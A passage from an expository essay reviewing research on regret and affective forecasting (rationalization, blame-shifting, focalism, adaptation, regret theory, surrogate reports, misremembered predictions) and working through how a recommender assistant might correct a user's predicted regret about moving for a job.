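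The evidence is thin. The difference between 5.31 and 3.80 just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.054), and the 3.80 is an average of only five people. If each of them had been one point happier, the difference would have shrunk to half a point. Averaging over all 38 students who received a verdict, regardless of what they thought of themselves, gives 5.05 for the computer and 4.44 for the clinicians. The students' dismissal of the computer was also inferred from their happier ratings, not observed. The students had not chosen anything, so they had nothing to regret. The nearest parallel for a recommender is a user who blames an AI adviser, and people's views of what a computer can judge have presumably changed since 1998.

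### Ten minutes after a rejection

The job study is stronger, because it had more people in each group and measured their feelings twice. Women at the University of Texas answered questions into a microphone to apply for a $25 job trying out products. Some believed that a single business student would decide, based on questions that had little to do with the job. Others believed that three students would hear answers to more relevant questions, and would turn them down only if all three independently agreed. About half of the women predicted how they would feel if rejected, and then all of the women received a rejection letter.

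The table gives the change in happiness since the start of the session, on a 10-point scale, for the women who had made predictions:

| Who decided | Predicted, at once | Reported, at once | Predicted, after 10 minutes | Reported, after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One student, weak questions | −2.10 | −0.40 | −1.90 | 0.00 |
| Three students, relevant questions | −2.11 | −0.68 | −2.00 | −1.26 |

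After ten minutes, the women with the unfair judge felt as they had at the start, but the women with the fair judges did not (p = 0.018). The two groups had made almost the same predictions. The passage of time can't explain the difference, because both groups waited ten minutes. It was probably because only the women with the unfair judge had a ready excuse.

But most of the forecasting error was already there right after the letter, when the gap between predicted and reported happiness was 1.70 points for the unfair decision and 1.43 for the fair one. Over the next ten minutes, the gap grew by 0.20 in the unfair group and fell by about half in the fair group. The psychological immune system could still have caused the early gap, since the women knew beforehand who would judge them and may have had their excuse ready. Or they may have misjudged how much losing $25 would hurt. So the experiment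 is fairly good evidence that an excuse speeds up recovery and that people fail to foresee this, but much weaker evidence that excuses account for most of the gap.

Making a prediction had no detectable effect on what the women later reported. There were hints of an effect in the first Monty Hall study, so it remains unclear whether asking for a prediction affects the later answer.

### Shifting the blame

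People often explain a bad outcome away by holding somebody else responsible. To test this, Gilbert and colleagues wrote a newspaper story about a baby who suffocates when a playpen collapses. In one version, the parents and the babysitter had taken every care. In the other, the parents had bought the playpen for a dollar at a garage sale, and the sitter left the baby alone for an hour while she watched soap operas. Worry and fear rose by only 0.12 points on a 9-point scale among women who read about the careless sitter, compared with 1.34 among women who read about the careful one. Other women, who read only summaries, predicted rises of 2.21 and 2.42, respectively.

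The two versions differed in more than blame, however. In the careless one, the baby also had severe brain damage and only two or three years to live, and the family was poorer and lived in a trailer in Mississippi. Any of these differences may have made readers in Virginia less upset, including for reasons that would not reflect well on them. Only 29 women read a full story, and it described someone else's loss, so they could feel sad about it but could not regret it.

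In *Errors in Affective Forecasting*, Stager (2010) measured regret directly. Her 253 students had ten minutes, alone or in groups of two to five, to plan a cheap series of flights home from New Zealand. Those who succeeded would enter a draw for $100. She told them most people managed it, but she had made the task impossible. Half of the students rated their regret from 1 to 7 as soon as time was up, and the other half first spent about ten minutes on unrelated questionnaires. In a separate experiment, 60 women imagined the same failure and predicted their regret either 30 seconds or ten minutes afterwards.

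| | Predicted, 30 seconds | Reported, at once | Predicted, 10 minutes | Reported, after about 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failed alone | 4.90 | 3.40 | 5.10 | 2.49 |
| Failed in a group | 4.50 | 2.64 | 4.33 | 2.56 |

People expected company to lower their regret, and at first it did. But within ten minutes, the students who had failed alone felt no more regret than the others, which nobody had predicted. An employee who involves a colleague in a decision to regret it less may therefore get only a few minutes' relief, although losing a chance at $100 is very different from making a decision about a career.

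Stager attributes the drop in regret among lone workers to a psychological immune system that has to work harder when there is nobody else to blame. Her figures only partly support this. The lone workers' regret fell by almost a point, but they did not disown the failure. They rated their personal responsibility at 5.20 out of 7 immediately and 5.46 after the delay, a difference that could be chance. They may have decided that the draw had never been worth much. Distraction may also have lowered their regret, since the delay gave them questionnaires to fill in as well as time to rationalize.

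The students in groups didn't blame each other much. When Stager asked them to rank what had influenced the result, only 8.5% put their partners first, while 47% put the task first. She suggests they may have been too polite to blame their partners. They did feel less responsible than the students who worked alone (3.63 against 5.34), but within the groups, those who felt less responsible didn't noticeably feel less regret. So working in a group may lower regret even when members don't blame each other.

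Predictions and reports can be compared only roughly because they came from separate experiments. Stager's significance tests also treat group members as independent, although they had just failed together and probably influenced one another, so the tests overstate the certainty of differences involving groups. The drop among lone workers doesn't have this problem and is the clearest evidence here that regret itself, not just general unhappiness, can fall within minutes.

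### Coming to like what one got

People can also keep blaming themselves but come to think better of the outcome. For example, before the Texas election, supporters of Ann Richards rated George W. Bush 2.93 on a scale from 1 (awful governor) to 7 (fantastic governor), and predicted they would rate him the same a month after he won. When that month had passed, they gave him 3.60. He had not yet taken office, so his performance as governor could not have changed their minds, though a month of news coverage might have. They also could not undo the result, which may matter because people seem to accept things less readily when they can still undo them.

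For decades, psychologists' main evidence that people revise values in this way came from the free-choice experiment. People rate a set of items, such as household goods or music albums, then choose between two that they rated about equally, and then rate everything again. The chosen item's rating usually goes up and the rejected item's goes down. The standard explanation was cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that clash or of acting against one's beliefs. On this account, rejecting something good is uncomfortable, so people lower their opinion of it.

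In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen proved that the same shift can appear when nobody's preferences have changed. They assumed only that first ratings are an imperfect measure of what people like, and that choices depend at least partly on what people like.

Suppose that a person gives items A and B the same first rating, and let D be how much more they really like A than B. Since ratings are imperfect, D is usually not exactly zero. Over many people it is positive about as often as it is negative, so it averages zero. Now suppose that each person picks the item they really prefer, which is A when D is positive and B when D is negative. Either way, they like the chosen item more than the rejected one by the size of D, ignoring its sign. If second ratings are right on average, then

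average second rating of chosen item − average second rating of rejected item = average of |D| > 0

The choice reveals a preference that the first ratings did not capture. Because those ratings were equal, the difference can be mistaken for a change of mind.

For example, imagine that many people rate two job offers at 5 each. In truth each of them likes one of the offers at 5.5 and the other at 4.5. If everyone takes the one they prefer, the second ratings will average 5.5 for the chosen job and 4.5 for the rejected one. If people choose less reliably and pick the job they prefer only 80% of the time, the average difference is still

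0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

A researcher would report that choosing had moved the ratings apart by 0.6 points, although nobody had rationalized anything.

Researchers can get around the flaw by adding a group that rates everything twice before choosing. Because these people haven't chosen yet, any shift in their ratings towards the item they later pick must come from imperfect measurement. Subtracting that shift from the one in the usual group leaves the effect of choosing. In *Choice Changes Preferences, Not Merely Reflects Them* (2021), Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman pooled experiments free of the flaw and still found an effect. So people do come to like what they have chosen somewhat more, but the older experiments don't reliably show how much.

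A recommender could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a user rates the old job and the new one at 5 each, takes the new job, and a year later rates it 6 and the old one 4. The recommender might attribute the change to rationalization, when the user had slightly preferred the new job all along and the first ratings were too coarse to show it.

The other classic source of evidence for dissonance is the induced-compliance experiment, in which people write an essay against their own opinion. According to the theory, people who feel free to refuse should move their opinion further towards the essay than people under orders, because they can't tell themselves that someone made them write it. Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues tested this with about 4,900 people in 39 laboratories, in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (2024). Opinions ended up about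 the same whether or not the researchers stressed that people were free to refuse. But people who wrote against their own view ended up with different opinions from people who wrote a neutral essay, so the writing itself seems to have affected their opinions, perhaps by making them think of arguments for the other side.

This result fits poorly with one part of the explanation of regret. If feeling responsible for a choice drives people to justify it, they should try hardest to explain away the bad outcomes of their freest choices. Stager's account of her lone workers relies on a similar idea. The replication doesn't rule this idea out, since an essay differs from a failed move, but it removes one of the better-known reasons for believing it.

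Both kinds of experiment also differ from regret in that nothing has gone wrong. The person who picks an album has usually just got something they like, so the results don't directly show that somebody whose move has failed will revalue the new city in the same way. The Texas voters are closer to that situation, but only 15 of them were on the losing side.

### Having other things to think about

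People also feel less about an outcome because they are busy with other things. Failing to foresee this is called focalism. It is clearest when people have nothing to rationalize, as when a fan's football team wins. Wilson, Wheatley and colleagues (2000), in *Focalism*, asked 27 fans at the University of Virginia to predict their happiness after a game about two months away. Some first filled in a prospective diary, estimating how long they would spend in class, with friends, eating and so on during a day just after the game.

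Virginia won. Fans who had not filled in the diary had expected to be 1.43 points above their usual happiness the next day, on a 9-point scale, but were 0.14 below it. Fans who had filled it in had expected to be only 0.08 above their usual happiness, and were 0.54 below it. The diary seems to have removed most of the error, although with 27 people the difference between the two groups' errors was only suggestive (p = 0.10). In a larger study of 88 fans, the diary also made predictions more moderate for the days after the game, but not for the day of the game itself. Fans who had filled it in also expected to think about the game less.

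Wilson and colleagues asked football fans on the Monday or Tuesday after a game what they had been thinking about that day. Of 283 answers, three mentioned football. Further experiments supported the idea that other events weaken people's feelings about an outcome mainly by distracting them from it, rather than by producing new feelings that cancel out the original ones.

Distraction makes a feeling come up less often, which is hard to measure because asking "How much do you regret moving?" reminds people of the move. Two users might both answer 5, even if one lies awake over the move every night and the other has not thought about it for months. The ratings would not reflect how much happier the second user had been during that time. Focalism may therefore produce a larger error in predictions of general happiness than in predictions of regret, because a question about regret undoes some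 of the distraction.

### Getting used to it

Adaptation is the hardest of these processes to isolate, because people who have had time to get used to an outcome have also had time to explain it and to find other things to do. None of these experiments varied familiarity while holding everything else fixed. The comparison between fair and unfair judges shows that time alone isn't always enough to make people feel better within ten minutes, but it doesn't show how much time alone would help over a year.

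People do expect to adapt. The assistant professors predicted a happiness of 3.42 for the first five years after a refusal and 4.97 for the next five. The later prediction was about right, but they underestimated how quickly people adapt, since those the university had refused already averaged 4.71 in the first five years. Over short periods, people seem to expect no fading of regret. Stager's predictors expected slightly more regret ten minutes after failing alone than thirty seconds after, a difference that could be chance. The lone workers who were asked after ten minutes reported much less regret than those asked at once.

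Adaptation is the more encouraging explanation of a low rating for the next user, because a strange city will probably become familiar to most people who stay long enough. But adaptation takes time, and a rating after one year doesn't reflect any bad months before it.

### Managing regret on purpose

People also try to manage regret deliberately. In *Reining in regret*, Reeck and LaBar (2024) had people make a series of choices with uncertain results. In one condition they were to treat each choice on its own, and in the other to think of the choices as a portfolio, as an investor might. The portfolio approach led to milder reactions to the outcomes and lower physiological arousal, but it did not change how much the prospect of regret influenced people's choices. A user who thinks of the move as one decision among many may therefore take a failure more calmly, but be just as inclined to avoid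 the risk beforehand.

*Measuring Experienced and Anticipated Regret Regulation* introduces a questionnaire about what people usually do to prevent regret before a decision and to manage it afterwards. Its analysis identifies six kinds of prevention and five of management, and people's scores were fairly stable over four weeks. If these habits are stable, some users will report low regret after nearly any outcome because they are good at managing it. An assistant that only compared their ratings with other people's could wrongly credit its recommendations for the low regret. However, people can only report strategies they know they use, so if Gilbert and colleagues are right that rationalization works mostly unnoticed, the questionnaire will miss much of what lowers regret.

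Gilbert and colleagues also suggest that rationalization may fail once people catch themselves doing it. For example, someone may decide that they never loved the spouse who left them, until a friend mentions the 47 love sonnets. This could be one reason people don't learn to allow for rationalization. Another could be that excuses made in advance can reduce the pleasure of success as well as the pain of failure. Someone who tells themselves that jobs like this are easy to find will have less to celebrate if they get it. The six studies did not test either possibility.

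Nearly three decades later, Gilbert doesn't seem to have become more hopeful about prediction. In an interview for Bold Reasoning with Peter Singer's *New Podcast Release*, Kasia de Lazari Radek asked him whether people can get better at predicting what will make them happy. "The short answer is no," he replied. He then gave a longer answer, which he called more interesting and which had no research behind it when he wrote *Stumbling on Happiness* in 2006. His *Scientific Papers & Chapters (by topic)* lists a new book, *Anything I Want?*, for 2026.

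### Feeling better, or telling it differently

A fall from 6 to 3 could mean that the user feels better, or only that they now describe the move more kindly. Gilbert and colleagues think it unlikely that people in their experiments were hiding disappointment to save face. The rejected job applicants would have had to contradict predictions they had made a few minutes earlier, which is also embarrassing. A wish to seem cheerful should also have raised everyone's ratings, but the women with fair judges still reported feeling worse ten minutes later. The lower arousal that Reeck and LaBar measured is even harder to explain as face-saving, although it followed a deliberate strategy rather than an unnoticed excuse.

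Distraction and adaptation leave people better off because they spend less time feeling bad, and neither requires them to believe anything false. Shifting the blame also relieves the feeling, but it can do harm. A user who decides that the estate agent ruined the move may sleep better and then sign the next lease without visiting the property. The blame is also unfair to the agent if they did nothing wrong, though the agent may really have been at fault, in which case the user has learned something.

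Coming to like the outcome is the most ambiguous case. The user may have found things in the new city that they didn't know they would enjoy, which is useful for others to know. They may have lowered their opinion of the old job only to feel better, and people disagree about whether that kind of contentment counts as a benefit. Or they may readily say that it all worked out but still feel a pang whenever an old colleague writes.

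Gilbert and colleagues draw a distinction that helps with this last possibility. They argue that a candid answer is hard to dispute when people say how they feel in general at the moment, but that when people say how they feel about something in particular, the answer may depend on which of several conflicting beliefs comes to mind first. "How much do you regret moving?" is a question of the second kind. Naming the decision makes the answer easier to compare with the earlier prediction, but it also makes it easier to mistake a revised account for a change in feeling. An assistant could also ask how often the user thinks about the move and how they feel when they do. A user whose account has changed but whose feelings haven't might still say that they think about it most days and don't feel great when they do.

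## Correcting a prediction of regret before acting on it

Excuses, distraction and adaptation start to ease regret only after something has gone wrong. A user who asks about moving to another city for a job can only predict how much a failure would hurt. If they overestimate it, they may turn down a good job.

### What a prediction that is too high costs

Regret theory offers a way to calculate what people give up to avoid regret. Bell, and separately Loomes and Sugden, proposed it in 1982 to explain why people sometimes depart from the standard theory of choice, which values an option by its possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Bell argued in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty* that money doesn't fully describe an outcome. A person who learns that another option would have turned out better also feels a loss, and may accept less money to avoid that feeling.

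Let x be the outcome a person gets and y the outcome the forgone option would have given. The theory then says

value of the outcome = v(x) + f[v(x) − v(y)]

Here v(x) is the value of the outcome by itself. The function f turns the difference between the two outcomes into an extra amount, which is negative (regret) if the forgone option would have been better and positive (rejoicing) if it would have been worse.

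Suppose that staying in the old job is worth 60 points to the user. Moving is worth 100 if it goes well and 30 if it goes badly, with equal chances, so it averages 65. Suppose also that regret counts only if the move fails, and call its size R. Then

value of moving = 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (30 − R) = 65 − 0.5R

A user who predicts a regret of 14 points values the move at 58 and stays. If they would actually feel a regret of only 7, the move is worth 61.5 and they should go. Both options are worth 60 at a regret of 10, so the better choice changes at that point. *The role of emotions in consumption choices*, a working paper on regret and consumer biases, treats people's ability to anticipate their emotions accurately as a crucial issue for the theory.

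The mistake leaves this user 1.5 points worse off on average, the difference between 61.5 and 60. Many overpredictions do no harm because they don't change the decision. With or without correction, a user who predicts 9 and would feel 4 moves, and one who predicts 30 and would feel 15 stays. Correction therefore matters most when the decision is close. This assumes felt regret is the right standard, which some people would dispute.

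### Regret for staying, and rejoicing

The calculation so far is unfair to the move, because a person can also regret having stayed. Let S be the regret the user would feel on learning that the move would have gone well, and let q be the chance that they would ever learn this. Then

value of staying = 60 − 0.5 × q × S

The chance q matters because people who turn down a job often never find out how it would have gone. Bell (1983), in *Risk Premiums for Decision Regret*, extended his theory to decisions where the outcome of the rejected option stays unknown.

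Suppose regret is proportional to how much better the other option would have been. A failed move leaves the user 30 points worse off than staying, and they predict a regret of 14 for it. Missing a successful move leaves them 40 points worse off, so the matching regret is about 18.7. The move has an even chance of succeeding, so if the user would certainly find out how it would have gone, staying is worth 60 − 9.3 = 50.7. Moving is then better, at 58, even if the predicted regret isn't corrected. If they would never find out, staying is better, at 60. Moving becomes the better option when the chance of finding out exceeds about 21%.

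In fact, if regret is proportional in this way and the user would always learn both outcomes, regret can't change the decision. Let k be the regret for each point of difference. The move's advantage is then

5 − 0.5 × 30k + 0.5 × 40k = 5 + 5k

which is positive however large k is. Somebody who greatly exaggerated both kinds of regret would still make the right choice. Exaggeration does harm here when something makes the two kinds uneven. One such thing is a question that mentions only one of them, so an assistant that asks "How much would you regret the move if it failed?" should also ask about staying.

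Predicted rejoicing needs the same care, because people may overpredict it too. If the user expected 10 points of rejoicing after a successful move, the move would be worth 0.5 × 110 + 0.5 × 16 = 63, and they would go. In *Be optimistic or be cautious?*, the study of allocation decisions, people expected to rate their feelings about a good outcome at 7.05 in one study and 6.94 in the other, and later reported 6.35 and 6.34. These gaps are slightly larger than those for bad outcomes. They also conflict with the studies of breakups, tenure and elections, in which people hardly overpredicted the effect of good events. If people overpredict both feelings, an assistant that corrects only regret will push them toward risk. *Biased Forecasting of Postdecisional Affect* advises people to discount both.

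### Multiplying by a ratio

The simplest correction multiplies the prediction by the ratio of reported to predicted regret from an earlier study. In the first Monty Hall study, where separate groups predicted and reported regret, the ratio was 3.52 ÷ 4.22, or about 0.83. Applying it reduces the user's 14 points to about 11.7 and makes the value of moving 59.2, so they still stay. The advice would change only if the ratio were below 10 ÷ 14, or about 0.71.

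It would be easy to conclude that overprediction is too small to matter here. But other ratios are just as easy to defend:

| Source of the ratio | Ratio | Corrected regret | Value of moving | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Monty Hall study, all items | 0.83 | 11.7 | 59.2 | Stay |
| The same, with 1 on the scale counted as zero | 0.78 | 11.0 | 59.5 | Stay |
| Second Monty Hall study, feeling items only | 0.64 | 9.0 | 60.5 | Move |
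| The same, with 1 on the scale counted as zero | 0.50 | 7.0 | 61.5 | Move |
| Near miss in the pricing contest without a consolation prize | 1.39 | 19.5 | 55.2 | Stay |

It is hard to know how much to correct a prediction of regret, partly because rating scales don't support ratios. On a scale from 1 to 7, which has no zero, a rating of 6 needn't mean twice as much regret as a 3. Subtracting 1 from every rating would give the scale a zero, but nobody has shown that going from 2 to 3 adds as much regret as going from 5 to 6. The studies also disagree, and all of them concern small prizes.

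The assistant also needs a way to estimate the regret of 14, since it can't get that number from a rating of 6 alone. It could ask the user how low the value of staying would have to be for them to move. If the user says 58, setting 65 − 0.5R equal to 58 gives a regret of 14. This puts regret and the jobs on the same scale, but the answer will also include anything else the user dislikes about the move, such as uncertainty or packing.

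### Pulling predictions toward the average

A ratio below 1 lowers every prediction. Regression, the usual statistical method, instead pulls each prediction toward the average regret that people later report. How far it pulls depends on how well predictions track those reports:

corrected prediction = average report + r × (spread of reports ÷ spread of predictions) × (user's prediction − average prediction)

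The spread is the standard deviation, and r is the correlation between what people predict and what they later report. An r of 0 means that predictions don't help identify who will regret a failure more.

Suppose that users predict a regret of 5 on average for a failed move and later report 4, that the two spreads are equal, and that r is 0.5. This correlation is an assumption, not a finding. For a user who predicts 6, the corrected figure is

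4 + 0.5 × (6 − 5) = 4.5

The formula leaves a prediction of 3 unchanged and raises a prediction of 2 to 2.5. It raises very low predictions, even though people predict too much regret on average, because a very low prediction is probably low partly by chance. Perhaps the user was in a good mood or skimmed the question. If r were 1, the formula would subtract one point from every prediction, and if r were 0, it would change every prediction to 4.

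The assistant would have to estimate r from its own users, since people repeating their earlier answers may have inflated the correlation of 0.78 in the first Monty Hall study. Some research designs could supply a separate correlation for each person. *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* describes a 14-day diary study in which people forecast each day how they would feel about an unpleasant event they were expecting, which yields up to 14 pairs of answers per person. But people move city too rarely to provide that many pairs, and skill at predicting one's reaction to a dull meeting may not carry over to predicting one's reaction to a move.

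A rough estimate of r may be good enough. With 30 pairs of answers, an estimated correlation of 0.5 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.7. Across that range, the corrected figure for the user who predicts 6 varies only from about 4.2 to 4.7. The average report matters more, and self-selection could make that average too low, because users who dread a failed move tend not to move.

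### Asking people who have already been through it

An assistant could also ignore the user's prediction and use what other people reported. Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues (2009), in *The surprising power of neighborly advice*, tested this approach in two experiments. In one, 25 women predicted how much they would enjoy a five-minute speed date. Some saw the man's photograph and profile, and others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed meeting him. According to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*, relying on the other woman's report halved the error in the predictions.

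In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that would supposedly reveal which of three personality types they were. Half of them read full descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about getting each one. The other half made their predictions knowing only how one other student had felt after getting the worst type. Everyone then got the worst type. Its description included having partners who leave for someone more suitable. The gap between predicted and actual feelings was 63% smaller among students who had relied on the other student's reaction.

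One objection is that people may adopt the reaction they read about. Before the speed date, every woman received whatever information she had not yet seen, so all of them knew what the other woman had thought. If her report moved their enjoyment closer to hers, it would look like a better basis for prediction even if the women's tastes had little in common. Students in the other experiment who read about someone else's reaction could have been influenced in the same way. An assistant that tells users that most people get over a failed move will probably also have some influence on how they react.

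Evidence from illness is less open to this objection, and illness is a far more serious matter. The Happier Lives Institute's review describes a study of people on hemodialysis, a regular treatment in which a machine filters the blood. On a scale from −2 to +2, patients rated their mood at 0.7. Healthy people rated theirs at 0.8 but predicted it would be −0.4 if they were patients. A report from one typical patient could have corrected most of that error.

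None of these studies measured regret, and one stranger isn't always a better guide than one's own prediction. To see when a stranger is better, take the earlier example, with average overprediction of 1 point, equal spreads and r = 0.5, and suppose that both spreads are 1.5 points. The typical error of each method, meaning the square root of its average squared error, would be:

| Basis for predicting a user's regret | Typical error |
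|---|---|
| The user's own prediction | 1.80 |
| The user's own prediction minus 1 | 1.50 |
| One other person's report | 2.12 |
| The average of many people's reports | 1.50 |
| Regression, using the average and the user's prediction | 1.30 |

One stranger does worst here because people differ a good deal in how much they regret a failed move. When the two spreads are equal, a single stranger's report beats the user's own prediction only if

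(average overprediction)² > 2 × r × (spread of reports)²

A stranger's experience is a better guide than a person's own prediction if people badly overpredict their regret, if their predictions are a poor indication of who will suffer more, or if most people react alike. Women meeting the same man for five minutes may well react alike. People leaving home for a new city probably vary more, since some have a family to uproot and others move alone.

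An assistant with many users can start from the average of their reports, rather than one stranger's report, and then adjust for the user's own prediction, as regression does. A language model could also make its own forecast from a description of the user. That forecast would have to be more accurate than the average on cases the model had not seen before, and the model might have learned people's mistaken beliefs about feelings from their writing.

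Users may not welcome other people's reports. In the speed-dating experiment, 75% of the women believed that the profile and photograph would have helped them more than another person's report for the date they had just been on, and 84% would have preferred the profile and photograph for a future date. A user who hears that most people rated their regret over a failed move at about 4 might reply that their own family circumstances are different.

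### Helping people predict better

An assistant could help the user make a better prediction instead of adjusting the number afterwards. One way is to have them recall similar events from their own past. Buehler and McFarland (2001) found that people overestimated their reactions less when they considered a range of past experiences than when they focused narrowly on the event ahead. For example, before asking a user how much they would regret a move, the assistant could ask about earlier moves or other gambles that failed.

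Past experience can correct a prediction only as well as the person remembers it. Meyvis, Ratner and Levav (2010), in *Why Don't We Learn to Accurately Forecast Feelings?*, describe earlier research in which people on a cycling holiday enjoyed it less than they had expected, but later remembered enjoying it as much as expected. After the 2000 American presidential election, supporters of both candidates also remembered stronger feelings than they had felt. So a user who once expected to be miserable over a failure may wrongly remember being miserable.

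Even an accurate memory may not help. In another experiment that Meyvis and colleagues describe, people learned by tasting that their enjoyment of a jellybean hardly depended on the flavour they had eaten just before. They remembered this correctly but still expected the order to matter for ice cream and songs.

A different remedy, aimed at focalism, is to think about what else will be going on in one's life. The football fans who first listed what they would be doing that day made more moderate predictions. It is unclear why, because in later experiments solving anagrams before answering had the same effect as filling in such a diary. Perhaps any demanding task interferes with judging feelings. If so, a diary would lead users who had predicted their regret correctly to underestimate it. An assistant that adds a diary should compare the resulting predictions with the regret users later report,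 as it would for any other correction.

### Why people don't correct themselves

It seems strange that people need this help, since everybody has lived through plenty of bad outcomes. Part of the explanation is that they forget what they predicted. The five studies by Meyvis and colleagues include the one with the Philadelphia Eagles fans. Four of them compared original predictions with what people remembered predicting and what they then felt. One, about students' important purchases, found the same pattern as the three shown here:

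| Event and measure | Predicted | Remembered prediction | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team loses the Super Bowl: general happiness, 1 to 7 | 3.95 | 4.47 | 4.89 |
| John McCain loses the 2008 election: happiness about the result, 1 to 9 | 1.89 | 2.44 | 2.73 |
| Effect of the previous jellybean on enjoyment of the next, in millimetres on a line | 29.8 | 12.4 | 10.3 |

Because they misremembered their predictions, the fans overlooked a little over half of their error, the McCain supporters about two thirds and the jellybean eaters nearly 90%. If the user who predicted a regret of 6 and later reported 3 overlooked 60% of their error in the same way, they would remember predicting about 4.2 and think they had been wrong by about 1 point instead of 3.

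The election study gives some evidence that people weren't adjusting their answers to look like good forecasters, because the error was about the same whether they first said how they felt or first recalled their prediction. Current mood seems to matter more. In another study, students tried to recall how happy they had expected to be if Barack Obama won the Democratic nomination. Those who did so while listening to cheerful Mozart recalled expecting 6.75 out of 9, and those listening to sombre Mahler recalled 5.54. The difference only just reached the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.050), and nobody had recorded what these students actually expected.

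An assistant that records each prediction when the user makes it could show the user that record before asking for the next one. After the jellybean test, Meyvis and colleagues showed some people their original predictions again, then asked everyone to predict how much the order of flavours would matter for ice cream. Those who saw their earlier predictions expected an effect 31.8 millimetres smaller than they had for jellybeans, while the others expected one 11.9 millimetres smaller (p = 0.024).

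This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit. Calculated from the published averages, the starting predictions of the people who saw their record were higher, at about 41 against 30, so they had more room to drop. Their final predictions averaged about 9, and the others' about 18. That is still a sizeable difference, but nobody ate the ice cream, so it is unknown whose predictions were more accurate. A reminder seems likely to help, and giving one takes little effort.

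Another obstacle, besides forgetting, is that people who cope better than they expected tend to credit something outside themselves (Wilson and Gilbert, 2005). A user who gets over a failed move might therefore credit the recovery to a kind new neighbour, and still expect to be crushed by the next failure if there is no such neighbour.

### Reasons to leave the prediction alone

An exaggerated prediction may be useful. Morewedge and Buechel (2013) argue that overpredicting one's feelings can motivate a person to work for the outcome they want. Predicted regret is also associated with health behavior, according to a 2016 meta-analysis by Brewer and colleagues. An assistant that talks somebody out of dreading a missed cancer screening could do more harm than the exaggerated prediction did.

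The job move shows what is at stake. Suppose that the user's dread makes them visit the city, check the rents and talk to future colleagues, and that this raises the chance of success from 50% to 60%. With a felt regret of 7, the move is then worth

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (30 − 7) = 69.2

instead of 61.5. Even with the uncorrected regret of 14, it is worth 66.4, so the user would go. Preparing for the move gains this user more than correcting the prediction would. But dread helps only if there is something to prepare and the user does it. If they simply stay at home, they bear the full cost of the exaggeration.

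It is also unclear whether the exaggeration itself motivates people. People who predict more regret may take more care, but an accurate prediction of 7 might have been enough to make this user visit the city. To find out, researchers would have to correct the predictions of randomly chosen people and see whether they then prepared less than the others.

In *Can anticipated regret promote rationality?*, Liu and Liu took nearly the opposite approach by making regret more prominent. In their first study, 133 students played a computer game in which each pump of a balloon added 10 points, but if the balloon burst, they lost everything they had earned on it. Half of the students first recalled a decision they strongly regretted and imagined how they would feel if they took a risk and lost. On balloons that didn't burst, they stopped after 6.05 pumps on average, compared with 7.29 for students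 who had recalled a routine activity. They were also more satisfied with their choices, rating their satisfaction 4.48 out of 7, compared with 3.85 for the other students.

This is decent evidence that thinking about regret makes people more cautious, but weaker evidence that it makes them choose better, because stopping early also gives up points and students who have just recalled a terrible decision may feel more satisfied with a balloon game by comparison. For an assistant, the more worrying implication is that the question itself can change the choice. Asking "How much would you regret this?" may lead some users to stay in jobs they should leave, even before the assistant has calculated anything.

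A reasonable compromise is to use the corrected figure when comparing the options, and to treat the user's own figure as a reason to ask what they are afraid of. A user worried about the rent can look it up, while one worried about being lonely may find other people's reports more useful. The assistant should tell the user that it has made the correction, since a user who finds out later may reasonably feel manipulated.

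Commercial interests make openness more important. *Anticipating a regrettable purchase* (Sevdalis, Kokkinaki and Harvey, 2008) considers shoppers who miss a good discount and then pass up a later, smaller one, partly because they expect to regret buying. It suggests that marketers should help such shoppers predict their feelings more accurately, or lead them to give those predictions less weight. A shopper might benefit from either, but the seller benefits whenever the shopper buys, whether or not the prediction was wrong. A company that earns a fee for each relocation has the same incentive to tell users that they will get over any regret about moving. Users would have more reason to believe this if the company published the predictions and later reports behind its correction, including those from people for whom the correction was wrong.

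## When to ask afterwards, and what changes the answer

Any correction to predicted regret relies on what users report later, which depends partly on when the assistant asks. The user whose move failed reported a 3 after a year. They might have said 2 on the day the new job fell through, or 5 in the week they heard that their old employer had promoted a colleague into their post. With a single follow-up, the assistant gets only one of these answers and can't tell how typical it is.

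### Straight after dessert

In the three main studies of *Cold Anticipated Regret versus Hot Experienced Regret* (Chun, Park and Thomas, 2019), people regretted unhealthy food more when they were about to eat it than when they had just finished. Most people expect the opposite: of 151 people asked when they would regret it more, about 73% said just after eating and 5% said before.

The first took place in a restaurant in Ithaca, New York, with a lunch buffet that included tiramisu and crème brûlée. On half of the days, servers handed out a questionnaire with the menu, and guests predicted how much they would regret eating dessert. On the other days, servers brought it with the bill, and guests who had eaten dessert rated their regret. These were the averages for 323 guests, on a scale from 1 to 7:

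| | Predicted before the meal | Reported straight after dessert |
|---|---|---|
| On a diet | 4.32 | 2.50 |
| Not on a diet | 2.25 | 1.79 |

Dieters overpredicted their regret by 1.82 points, about four times as much as other guests. But everybody in the first group made a prediction, including the 43% of dieters who didn't plan to have dessert, while the second group included only people who had chosen to eat it. If the dieters who meant to skip dessert predicted an average of 6, the other dieters must have predicted

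(4.32 − 0.43 × 6) ÷ 0.57 ≈ 3.05

The gap would then be about half a point. The published statistics also suggest that only about ten dieters rated their regret after dessert, so the restaurant figures are weak evidence on their own.

The second study avoided the problem of people choosing whether to indulge. Research assistants approached about 70 smokers on a university campus who had just finished a cigarette. Half rated their regret over that cigarette, and half predicted their regret over the next one. Among smokers who strongly wanted to quit, predicted regret averaged 5.07 and reported regret averaged 3.08. Among those with little wish to quit, the averages were 3.36 and 2.76, a difference that could be due to chance. Since everyone had just smoked, a difference in craving can't explain the gap between predicted and reported regret.

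In the third study, 300 smokers answered online. Half predicted their regret over their next cigarette. The others said how many hours ago they had last smoked, up to 48, and how much they regretted it now. The figures are estimates for people well above or below the average wish to quit:

| | Predicted | Reported within an hour | Reported after more than an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong wish to quit | 5.05 | 4.15 | 5.03 |
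| Weak wish to quit | 2.30 | 2.27 | 2.69 |

Among smokers who badly wanted to quit, the gap between predicted and felt regret was 0.90 points within the hour and 0.02 points later. A researcher who asked only within the hour would conclude that these people overestimate how much regret they will feel, but asking only later would lead to the conclusion that they predict it almost perfectly.

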